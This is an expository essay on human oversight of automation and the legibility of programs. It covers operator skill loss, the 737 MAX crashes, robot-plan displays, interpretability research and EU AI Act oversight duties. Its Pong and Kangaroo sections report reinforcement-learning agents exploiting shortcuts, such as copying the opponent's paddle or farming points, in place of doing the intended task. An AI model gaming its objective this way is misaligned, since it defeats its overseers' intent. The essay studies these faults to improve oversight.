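In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained that designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore spends most of the time watching, and has to take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where computers had taken over much of the routine control.

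Taking over from a computer requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. A novice overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a computer do the job may have become a novice again, and she has to act just when the process is behaving strangely. She may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her own corrections.

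If an automated plant needs a person to step in once every 10,000 hours, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year will do so about once every five and a half years. If engineers make the automation ten times more reliable, the interval becomes 55 years, longer than most careers. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. Simulators can provide some of that training, but only for faults that someone has anticipated.

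An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing lately. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to respond to a sudden failure doesn't have that time. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor the process, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

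Automation can also hide a failure while it develops. For example, a controller that keeps a tank full will open the inlet wider as a leak grows, so the level looks normal until the inlet can't open any further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Bainbridge argues that an operator cannot check a computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, because the computer can weigh more factors than a person and do it faster. If the operator has to monitor the details, she says, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if another way would be technically more efficient. This extends Boden's argument for intelligible programs to programs that are already running.

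Wickens (2021) uses a lumberjack analogy in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* to argue that the more automation helps when it is correct, the more harm it does when it fails.

Operators may also lack real authority over the system. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, describes a computer adviser whose solutions a person can only accept or reject, although she remains responsible for the outcome. She may accept everything it proposes if wrongly overriding it would get her into serious trouble, or look for reasons to reject everything if she distrusts it. Either way, she stops using her own judgement. Woods cites a 1976 report on the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens as evidence that automation had put operators in this position, and also for the worry about lost skills.

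### Automation that pilots could not see

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show what can happen when operators don't know that a program is acting. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) explain that Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design, which made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply and stall. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle.

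On both flights, a faulty sensor made MCAS wrongly push the nose down. The pilots could in principle have corrected this by hand, but the cockpit gave them no way to tell that MCAS was active or what it was doing, and the flight crew manual did not mention MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the warning for another system.

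Operators don't need to see everything. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which silently corrects skids in cars and saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers have little use for a display of its workings because they never have to take over from it. Boeing treated MCAS as the same kind of system, but a single bad sensor was enough to make it dangerous. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that MCAS might have been safe to leave in the background if, among other changes, it had required consistent readings from several sensors.

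### A robot with its plan on a screen

When operators may have to step in, a designer can try to show them what the program is doing. This is easiest if the program consists of parts that mean something to a person. A *reactive plan* is a program of this kind. It is a list of goals in order of priority, each with a condition that activates it and a set of actions that pursue it. In simplified form, the robot does this:

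```
repeat:
    find the highest-priority goal whose condition holds
    carry out the next action for that goal
```

The robot keeps checking the conditions and drops what it is doing if a more important goal becomes active. It doesn't plan a long sequence of moves.

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) used a plan like this for R5, a small tracked robot that searches a space for people. The plan has six goals, listed here from highest to lowest priority.

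| Goal | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | an obstacle is close, and the robot is not busy confirming that it has found a person | shut down for a fixed time to save the battery |
| Protect motors | the motors draw too much current | stop, signal for help and wait |
| Look while moving | the robot is moving but its head is not scanning | scan ahead for obstacles |
| Detect human | there is heat nearby and an obstacle ahead, and the robot has moved on since it last found someone | move and flash lights to get the person to walk in front of it |
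| Emergency avoid | the corner sensors detect something close | back away and turn |
| Roam | the robot is not asleep | explore, steering around obstacles |

Sleep is an exception to the fixed order. Its priority starts very low and rises over time, so the robot gets some work done between rests. It sleeps only near an obstacle because people might trip over it in the middle of the floor.

Suppose R5 is roaming and gets too close to a wall. The corner sensors detect the wall, which activates Emergency avoid. This goal outranks Roam, so the robot backs away and turns. Once the wall is out of range, the condition no longer holds and the robot goes back to roaming.

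As it runs, R5 sends the status of each part of its plan over a wireless link. A program called ABOD3 draws the plan as a diagram and highlights the active parts. A computer also stores each status report with its time, producing a trace. The highlighted goals are the ones that select the robot's actions, so the display is tied to the program's decisions, unlike the pump's "stopped for safety" message.

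The display could help an operator trace a fault by distinguishing failures that would otherwise look the same. If R5 drives into a wall while the display highlights Roam and leaves Emergency avoid dark, an operator who knows the plan can infer that the robot never detected the wall, and check its corner sensors. If Emergency avoid lights up and the robot still drives forward, she should suspect the actions for that goal, or the motors.

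### What observers understood

Wortham and colleagues tested whether the display improved people's mental models of the robot. In their first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5, and about half also saw the live plan. The researchers matched the groups as closely as they could for gender and programming experience, among other things. In the second experiment, 55 adults watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol, with the display on for some periods and off for others.

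Afterwards, participants described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. One researcher, who did not know who had seen the display, scored the answers for accuracy.

| | Video only | Video and display | Robot only | Robot and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Average accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
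| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display nearly doubled accuracy scores in both experiments, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. This is good evidence that a live view of a well-structured program improves people's mental models, particularly as nobody had explained the diagram to them. The benefit doesn't seem to depend on a screen. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers found a comparable improvement in initial experiments when a robot spoke aloud as it selected its behaviours.

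Still, people who saw the display scored less than 60% on average. Some participants, including some with science or engineering degrees, thought R5 was building a three-dimensional map or looking for certain colours. At the science centre, the share who said they understood the objective rose to 89%. A display may therefore make people more confident than their understanding justifies, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the question about the objective covered less than the accuracy score did.

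A display can show why a robot is doing something while most people watching it miss the reason. The display highlighted Sleep whenever R5 rested, but when the researchers asked why the robot stopped every so often, only one of the 23 people who had seen the display with the video said it was sleeping. The question was ambiguous, because R5 also paused to look around. The researchers reworded it for the second experiment, and six of 55 people then answered correctly.

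R5 also worked properly throughout, with no seeded faults, so the experiments don't show whether people would have noticed a fault, found its source or stopped the robot in time. Observers did get a better mental model within a few minutes, which probably helps with all three. But they were watching a new and interesting robot, whereas Bainbridge's operators have to watch a familiar machine for months while nothing happens.

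### Plans from a language model

Wortham and colleagues wrote R5's plan by hand, but a language model can now produce a robot's plan from a typed request. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for checking such plans for a pair of robot arms. The plan appears as a row of boxes with names such as "pick and place". Each box opens to show the smaller steps that move the arm or work the gripper; "pick and place" has nine. Before the robot moves, the user can run the plan in a simulation, step through it and change the details. She then operates the robot as it carries out the plan.

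The researchers asked 35 people to do one of three kitchen tasks, such as setting a table, with three versions of the interface. The full version had all these features. A reduced version showed only the larger steps and did not let people edit or step through them. A third hid the plan, so people could change the robot's behaviour only by rewriting their request.

People rated the full version as more transparent than the version with no plan, with average scores of 4.77 and 4.34, and they felt more in control. Schroder and colleagues conclude that seeing the larger steps is not enough and people need to interact with the whole plan. This may be right, but ratings for the reduced version did not differ significantly from those for either other version. With 35 participants, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from seeing more of the plan and how much from being able to change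 it.

These ratings measure how transparent a robot seems, not whether anyone can find a fault. They come from part of a questionnaire that Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) carefully developed with 1,223 participants in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements about, for example, how predictable the robot's behaviour is. Someone could find the robot's list of steps clear and give the robot the highest ratings without noticing that it will put the cup on the wrong side of the bowl.

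To measure fault detection, researchers could put faults into some of the plans and count how many of those faults people find with each version. They would also have to count how often people object to correct plans, because someone who rejects every plan will catch every fault.

The experiment's closest measure of this was task success, which did not differ significantly between versions. People also rated the full version as more work than the reduced one, with average scores of 38 and 30 on a standard workload measure. This difference was significant only for the easiest task, clearing the table, where people had less use for the extra detail.

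Some participants also ran into real failures. Six said that similar requests had produced different plans. Sometimes the language model had put the steps in a different order, which left an arm in an awkward position where it could not reach its target. Participants noticed that the robot had failed but did not know why, and several were frustrated. The boxes listed where the gripper should go but not how the arm's joints would get it there, so even a readable plan left out the detail that explained the failure.

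### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Professionals may behave differently from visitors to a science centre. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Their situation is much closer to the one Bainbridge described.

In the first two experiments, the displays showed what individual automated components were doing, including interlocks, controllers and small automatic programs. The results appear to confirm that such displays improve crews' performance. In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole operating procedures and separate displays showed its activity, but the benefit did not appear.

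One possible reason for the difference is that operators need more context to judge a procedure than to understand an interlock. If an interlock is keeping a pump from starting, an operator can see why at once from a display that marks the interlock as active. If a program is on the ninth step of a long procedure, she learns much less from a display that marks step nine. She also needs to know whether the procedure is right for the state of the plant and whether the earlier steps had their intended effects. A crew that works through the steps itself picks up much of this along the way. This explanation is only a guess, since the displays and the tasks differed too.

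Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts more like an independent agent. Their third result matters for AI systems because people increasingly want these systems to carry out long tasks on their own. Operators may need the most help with automation at this level, where simple displays may also be least useful.

Too much information can also do harm. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 simulator experiment in which displays of this kind overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They also reviewed tests of an influential US military framework that sets out, in levels, what an automated agent should disclose to the person supervising it. More disclosure sometimes improved performance and trust, but it had little effect on workload, and there was only weak evidence that it made people more aware of the situation. Researchers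 had also interpreted the levels differently, so their results are hard to combine.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found that showing people the reasoning of systems that steer ships away from collisions affected their situation awareness and performance, but not their mental workload. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, reports that greater transparency makes people's use of automation more accurate. Letting operators choose how much to see, an obvious remedy for overload, made their use no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

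Displays often help, but the benefit depends on what information they show and what the operator has to do with it. A display that works for one kind of automation may not work for another.

### A clear model whose mistakes people missed

The most worrying result for defenders of legible structure comes from a simpler task, estimating the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments on this task with 3,800 people in total. Some participants saw how the model multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added up the results, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose versions that gave practically the same predictions.

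People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. By this measure they had good mental models, as did the people who saw R5's plan. But the people who saw the two-feature model's workings were no better at following its output when it was right.

The researchers also included unusual apartments for which the model's prediction was badly wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Suppose a model adds $300,000 for each bathroom. It will then add $600,000 for two extra bathrooms that hardly any buyer of a one-bedroom apartment wants. People who saw the model's workings corrected its large errors less than people who saw only its predictions, even though seeing the formula should make such mistakes easier to spot.

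The researchers' explanation is information overload. People who were busy reading the formula may have paid less attention to the apartment and so overlooked its odd combination of rooms. To test this in a further experiment, the researchers drew some participants' attention to the unusual features. For those participants, seeing the workings was no longer a clear disadvantage.

The participants were online workers estimating prices, and professionals who use one model every day might stop being distracted by its formula. Still, unlike most of the studies of displays, the experiment measured whether people could correct a system's mistakes, and it found that understanding the system better did not make them better at this. To find the mistake, people had to compare the formula with the case in front of them, but the display drew their attention to the formula.

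An alert about unusual cases deals with this directly. The operators of the Therac-25 needed a similar warning about their dose readings. But an alert covers only the cases its designer recognised as unusual, and operators who rely on it may stop looking for others. Bainbridge had the same worry about alarms.

### What EU law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or judging whether someone can repay a loan, and some AI components of products already subject to EU safety rules.

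Article 13 requires the provider to make a system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. Where relevant, the instructions must explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs, which can serve as a trace.

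Angelopoulos and colleagues quote an earlier wording that would have required people to be able to "reasonably understand the system's functioning". The final text is less demanding. A bank clerk, for example, may be able to interpret a credit score and use it properly with very little idea of how the system produced it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, to disregard or override the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

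The duty to provide a stop control is the easiest of these to check, because an inspector can press the button and see what happens. The provider still has to work out what a safe state is for each use.

The duty to enable people to detect anomalies is harder to meet. Article 14 does not say what share of anomalies people should be able to find, or how long they should be able to keep watching. A provider could test detection by seeding faults while overseers work at their normal pace, without knowing when a fault is coming. The results would be much better evidence than a clear display or users who say they understand it, since neither shows that those users can catch a mistake.

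Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This partly addresses the problem Woods described, since an overseer with real authority is less likely to feel she has to accept everything. Whether she dares to use that authority will also depend on how her employer treats her if she stops the system unnecessarily.

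These duties do not apply yet. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

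## Learned programs that people can read

People wrote nearly all of the programs described so far, so somebody once knew what each routine was for. A computer can also learn how to do a task, in which case nobody may ever have understood the resulting program.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI research, gives an early example in *Human Window on the World* (1985). In 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a chess program in Toronto that played only one kind of endgame, king and queen against king and rook. Nobody had a complete set of rules for playing this endgame, so Thompson had the machine work backwards through every possible position, about four million of them, and store the best move for each in a table. To play, the program only had to look up the position.

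The table lists moves without reasons. A player who wonders why the queen should go to a particular square can look up the positions that follow, but will find only more moves. A reviewer couldn't realistically read the whole table, because at ten seconds an entry it would take about 11,000 hours, or six years of full-time work.

The table can still be reliable even if nobody understands its strategy. If each entry also recorded how many moves away the win was, a short program could check every entry against its neighbours. This check is possible only because chess has exact rules and a definite goal. For most programs that could do harm, people have to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable, and to do that they need to follow it.

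### The human window

Michie thought people can follow a program only if it falls within what he called the human window. A program falls outside the window if it requires people to remember too much or calculate too much. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes the programs inside the window as those with the right balance of storage and computational complexity.

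Noughts and crosses is small enough to show all three possibilities.

| Method | What a person has to remember | What a person has to work out at each move |
|---|---|---|
| Look up every position | up to 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements of the board, though many can't occur | nothing |
| Search every continuation | the rules of the game | at the start, up to 9! = 362,880 orders in which to fill the squares |
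| Follow rules about patterns | a few rules, such as "block a line that the opponent is about to complete" | which patterns are on the board |

Thompson's table is a very large example of the first method. A chess program that looks ahead through millions of moves uses the second. Its code may be short enough to read in an afternoon, but a person who has read it all can still have no idea why the program moved a particular pawn.

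In *The Creative Computer* (1984), Michie and Johnston warned, much as Boden had, that people would lose control of computer systems outside the human window. They thought this was merely frustrating in many uses of computers at the time, but could cause a major crisis once computers ran nuclear power stations and military warning systems. Engineers had traditionally tried to use their machines as economically as possible, and Michie and Johnston wanted them to put human comprehension first.

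The human window is a helpful idea, but it doesn't define how many rules are too many, or for whom. Researchers can find this out only by giving people learned programs and measuring what they can do with them.

### Testing whether people can use what a program has learnt

Michie proposed three standards for a program that learns from examples, as Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. The weak standard requires the program's predictions to improve as it sees more data. The strong standard also requires it to express what it has learnt in symbols, such as logical rules. The ultra-strong standard further requires it to teach those rules to people, who must then do better than people who studied only the examples.

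Most machine learning meets only the weak standard. Muggleton and colleagues wrote that nobody had documented an attempt to demonstrate the ultra-strong one, mainly because nobody had a way to measure whether people understood a program. They borrowed a method from schools. A person studies a program briefly and then answers questions about it, and the share of correct answers measures how comprehensible it is. Here is one of their examples, put into near-English:

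```
X is p of Y if X is p1 of Z and Z is p1 of Y
X is p1 of Y if X is the father of Y
X is p1 of Y if X is the mother of Y
John is the father of Mary
Mary is the mother of Harry
```

A learning system can invent a useful concept without knowing that English already has a word for it. Its program might use *p1* for "parent" and *p* for "grandparent". Most people will then find it harder than it should be to work out whether John is *p* of Harry, because the names don't help.

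In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that comprehension depended on such anonymous concepts as well as on the program's complexity, which fits the earlier experiment on variable names. In the second, people could not work out a relation from a set of examples, but they applied it correctly after reading a definition produced by Metagol, a learning system. So a machine can learn something that people fail to learn from the same examples, and its output can be in a form they can use.

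In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) asked whether such explanations can also make people worse at a task. They first tried ordinary noughts and crosses with undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the children had more information than they could take in.

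The researchers therefore disguised the game. In the Island Game, players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game is noughts and crosses with the squares moved around, but few people are likely to recognise it.

A learning program worked out a strategy for the first player. The strategy's rules use the term *pair*, which means two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty.

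- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that once your opponent has blocked it, you can win in two.

Ai and colleagues recruited 90 online workers. Each worker chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in 15 new positions. During training, everyone saw which of two moves was right, and half also saw the learned rule, in words and pictures, applied to that position. The analysis covered the 58 workers whose first scores were close to the average, 29 in each group.

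The explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins. For two-move wins, people who had seen the explanations did better afterwards than those who had not (*p* = 0.028), but for three-move wins they did worse (*p* = 0.005). A *p*-value of 0.028 means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Because there are three comparisons, a strict reader would want a value below about 0.017 for each. Only the worse result for three-move wins meets that standard.

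Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with two limits, which make Michie's window more precise. The first concerns how hard a rule is to learn. They treat a learner as someone who searches through all the programs that a set of templates allows. With *m* templates, *p* basic concepts and at most *j* conditions in each clause, the number of programs with *n* clauses is

m^n × p^((1 + j)n).

In this game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 × 2^3 = 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 programs and four allow about a million. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses when written out in full, which allows about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues estimated that the online workers could manage two clauses and that a group of students could manage four.

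The second limit is that an explanation doesn't help if following it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly. This would account for the one-move wins, since anyone who knows how to win can look for a line to complete.

The second limit is close to common sense. The first is plausible, but the experiment does not test it independently, because the researchers estimated how many clauses people could manage from what participants in the same study wrote about their strategies. Also, probably no one learns a game by searching through billions of programs. The formula is probably best treated as a way to rank rules by difficulty. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* keeps both limits and compares different teaching orders, since people might cope with a hard rule if they learn its parts first.

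The written answers also suggest that asking people whether they understand a rule can mislead. Thirty of the online workers gave reasons for some of their moves. For two-move wins, only 2 of the 37 answers from people who had seen explanations described the rule well, compared with 1 of the 33 from the others. Nobody described the rule for three-move wins well. People who can use a rule therefore cannot always state it, which matters if an overseer has to convince a manager to stop a system.

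In both studies the learned rules were correct and people only had to apply them, so neither study tested whether people can notice when a rule is wrong, as an overseer must.

### A Pong player that watched the wrong thing

Researchers in Germany found a wrong rule of this kind by reading a learned program for playing Pong, a 1970s video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*). They trained programs by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to prefer those that earn points.

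Usually a single neural network turns the picture on the screen into an action, and nobody can read the steps in between. Delfosse and colleagues made every decision pass through named features.

1. The program lists the objects on the screen, such as the ball and the two paddles, with their positions.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between them, such as the vertical distance from one paddle to the other.
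3. A *decision tree*, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, selects the action.

A small neural network first learnt to play the game, and the researchers then converted it into the decision tree. A reviewer can trace any move through the questions that led to it.

The program played well, but when the researchers followed its questions, they saw that it had learnt to copy its opponent. It was comparing the height of its own paddle with the height of the opponent's, and largely ignoring the ball. The built-in opponent always follows the ball with a small delay, so its paddle is nearly always at the ball's height (the correlation was 99.6%).

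The researchers confirmed this with a version of Pong in which the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. The program's score fell to the level of random play. So did the score of an ordinary neural network, which had learnt the same shortcut without anyone noticing.

They then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the program, which took less than six hours. The program could no longer use the opponent's paddle, and it learnt to play both versions. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, with a maximum of 21.

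| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 16.4 | no better than random |
| Readable program, before the correction | 17.2 | no better than random |
| Readable program, after the correction | 17.5 | able to play |
| Human | 14.6 | not tested |
| Random moves | −20.7 | not tested |

The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the variation between runs, so no amount of testing on the ordinary game would have revealed the fault. A tester would have had to hide the opponent, and had no reason to try that until somebody had read the program. The Pong program is therefore one of the clearest cases in which legible structure helped people find a fault. The structure also helped them correct the fault, because the wrong feature had a name and they could delete it.

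*Importance maps*, another popular way of explaining neural networks, failed here. They highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a decision. For the ordinary networks, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. A map can show that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not how the network was using it.

People can sometimes find a fault without reading the program. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so programs learnt to stay there and punch. Anyone who watched for a minute could see this. Watching Pong would not have revealed the program's fault, because the paddle was usually in the right place.

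Corrections can also cause new faults. In Skiing, the researchers wanted their program to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distance from the flags. The program learnt to stop between them and stay there, so they had to add a second reward for speed.

Delfosse and colleagues' method did at least as well as ordinary networks on the nine games they tried, but there are good reasons not to expect the same success elsewhere. The method took nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, and people chose in advance which features the program could use. The researchers say it would need new kinds of concept for mazes like the one in Ms. Pac-Man. A robot in a hospital would need many more, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

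Later in 2024, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* presented the first complete version of this design in which the program learns to find objects without labelled examples. Rules still determine the final decision, but a neural network now supplies the objects. This makes the method more widely usable but somewhat less legible. If the network mistakes a paddle for the ball, the program will keep missing the ball, and a reviewer won't be able to tell why from the rule about the ball, which is sensible.

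### One hundred thousand rules

Pong needs only a few features, but Muehlhauser, in a post for MIRI, asks how transparency changes as systems grow. He accepts that a program with 200 logical rules might be more transparent than a *Bayesian network* with 200 nodes. (A Bayesian network represents uncertain facts as nodes linked by probabilities.) But he is not sure this holds for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. People can at least query the network for the probability of a fact, which a system of rules doesn't necessarily allow.

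Some arithmetic supports his doubt. At a minute each, a reviewer could read 100,000 rules in about 1,700 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work, which is slow but possible. But if any rule can interfere with any other, she also has to consider the pairs. There are 19,900 pairs among 200 rules, and about 5 billion among 100,000. Each rule is still easy to read, but nobody can work out what they do together.

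Ai and colleagues describe early work in which a learning program produced decision trees for chess endgames, using features that people had carefully selected. The trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them. A decision tree has a legible form, and the Pong program shows how useful that can be, but a large enough tree is little easier to understand than Thompson's table.

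A system's legibility probably depends most on how much of it a reader can safely ignore. If only twenty of a system's 100,000 rules can affect a pump's motor, a reviewer who can tell which twenty can check the motor in half an hour, but otherwise she has to read every rule. Asking whether a system belongs to a legible type doesn't help much. Muehlhauser notes that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes may be no more transparent than a large neural network if its nodes don't correspond to concepts that people recognise.

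### Neural networks with most of their connections removed

A person reading an ordinary neural network can ignore almost none of it. The network consists of simple units called neurons, and numbers called *weights* set how strongly one neuron affects another. Nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron affects many others. The Camry's global variables posed a similar problem, but neural networks are harder to read because their neurons have no names and a single neuron often plays a part in several unrelated tasks.

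In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this during training. They trained small language models to predict the next piece of a Python program. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections for a reader to follow.

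The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and connections, or *circuit*, that could do the task about as well as they required. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

One task was to close quoted text with the right mark. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes, which are neurons or the channels between them, and 9 connections.

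1. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
2. Later, a component that copies information from earlier in the text uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's number to the current position.
3. The network reads the sign of that number and produces the matching mark.

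Gao and colleagues also checked that the network really worked this way. It could still do the tasks when they froze everything outside the circuits at its average value, but did them very badly when they removed only the circuits. An explanation that passes both checks is much more trustworthy than one that just sounds right.

### A fault in counting brackets

The most interesting circuit for an overseer determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It takes an average over all the text so far and closes two brackets if the average is above a threshold, rather than counting how many are still open.

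Suppose each opening bracket scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the network closes two brackets if the average score is above 0.15 and one if it is below. A list with one opening bracket in ten pieces of text averages 0.1, so the network correctly closes one. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, which in ten pieces of text average 0.2, so the network correctly closes two. But if the inner list extends the text to 100 pieces, the average falls to 0.02 and the network closes only one bracket when it should close two.

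Gao and colleagues predicted this fault from the circuit, and it appeared when they gave the network long lists. They also predicted that a stray opening bracket in a comment would make the network close two brackets instead of one, and it did. The problem with long lists also appeared in ordinary networks of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read. As with Pong, people found the fault first in a readable program and then in an unreadable one.

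This suggests that legible programs can be useful even where they are too weak to do the real work. If they tend to learn the same shortcuts as stronger programs, a reviewer can study the legible program to learn what to test in the stronger one. The evidence is only two examples, both from simple tasks, and a stronger network may also have shortcuts that a small one cannot learn.

### What the readability costs

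Gao and colleagues say that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of comparable ability. They hope to reduce this, but they think it unlikely that sparse networks will ever match the most capable models.

In a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. But the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

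The Pong program was legible and still played as well as an ordinary network. It also trained faster, but people had already supplied the objects and relations, so it had much less to learn. Making a program legible may reduce its capability little or not at all when people know the right concepts, but reduces it substantially when the program has to learn its own concepts and keep them readable.

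Even a sparse network takes a lot of work to read. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. The parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9, so someone who came across them might work out what they do. The corresponding parts for the bracket task have about 1,500 connections, and the researchers think that circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task. This seriously limits an overseer, who is often looking for behaviour that nobody has thought of.

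*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), a follow-up, examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. The tests included one of OpenAI's sparse models and, for comparison, an ordinary model with about 70 million weights. If the result holds up, a reviewer could start with the network itself without first choosing a task.

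Muehlhauser's question about scale applies here too. Even if each of ten million weights had a clear explanation, one person would need more than 90 years to read them all at a minute apiece, without considering how the weights work together. Gao and colleagues expect that people will need other programs to do much of this reading. A reviewer would then have to decide how far to trust those programs' summaries. The researchers also admit that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no amount of reading would be enough.

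Gao and colleagues suggest a less demanding option, which is to build a readable sparse network that explains only the most important behaviour of an ordinary one, such as deception or refusing requests. They connected a sparse network to an ordinary one by training translators between the two, so that a change in one produces a corresponding change in the other. When they altered the sparse network's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, the ordinary network became much more likely to close with the wrong one. A second test, on colons at the ends of lines, had a weaker effect. Somebody would have to choose which behaviour to explain in advance, so this approach could miss faults that nobody expected. The researchers who found the fault in Pong, for example, were not looking for a program that watched its opponent.

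## Software built from named concepts and rules

Many of the faults described so far, including the one in the first hospital pump and the Therac-25's timing fault, were hard to find because a single behaviour depended on code in several places. Meng and Jackson, the MIT researchers who want a direct correspondence between code and behaviour, have proposed a way of building ordinary software to avoid this problem.

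### Concepts and the rules between them

The pattern divides a program into concepts and synchronizations. A *concept* is an independent service with its own data and actions and one purpose that users would recognise, such as commenting, upvoting or checking passwords. The Password concept, for example, can set a user's password, check one that someone types in, and test whether a proposed one meets the site's requirements. It cannot call other concepts or refer to their data. It identifies users only by arbitrary codes, so the same concept would work in a shop or a hospital.

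Boden wanted separable subroutines with comments that explain their purpose, and a concept comes close to this. Its specification begins with the purpose and includes a short example of normal use. In the example for Password, a user sets the password "secret", and then checking "secret" succeeds and checking "wrong" fails. Programmers can turn the example into a test.

A *synchronization* is a rule that connects concepts. Here is one from a lecture by Jackson and Meng (2026), in *synchronization*, put into near-English:

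```
when   someone deletes a post
where  a comment is attached to that post
then   delete that comment
```

A rule's "when" part lists the actions that trigger it, the optional "where" part looks up facts in the concepts' data, and the "then" part lists the actions that follow. For example, if a post has twelve comments, a rule for deleting its comments deletes all twelve.

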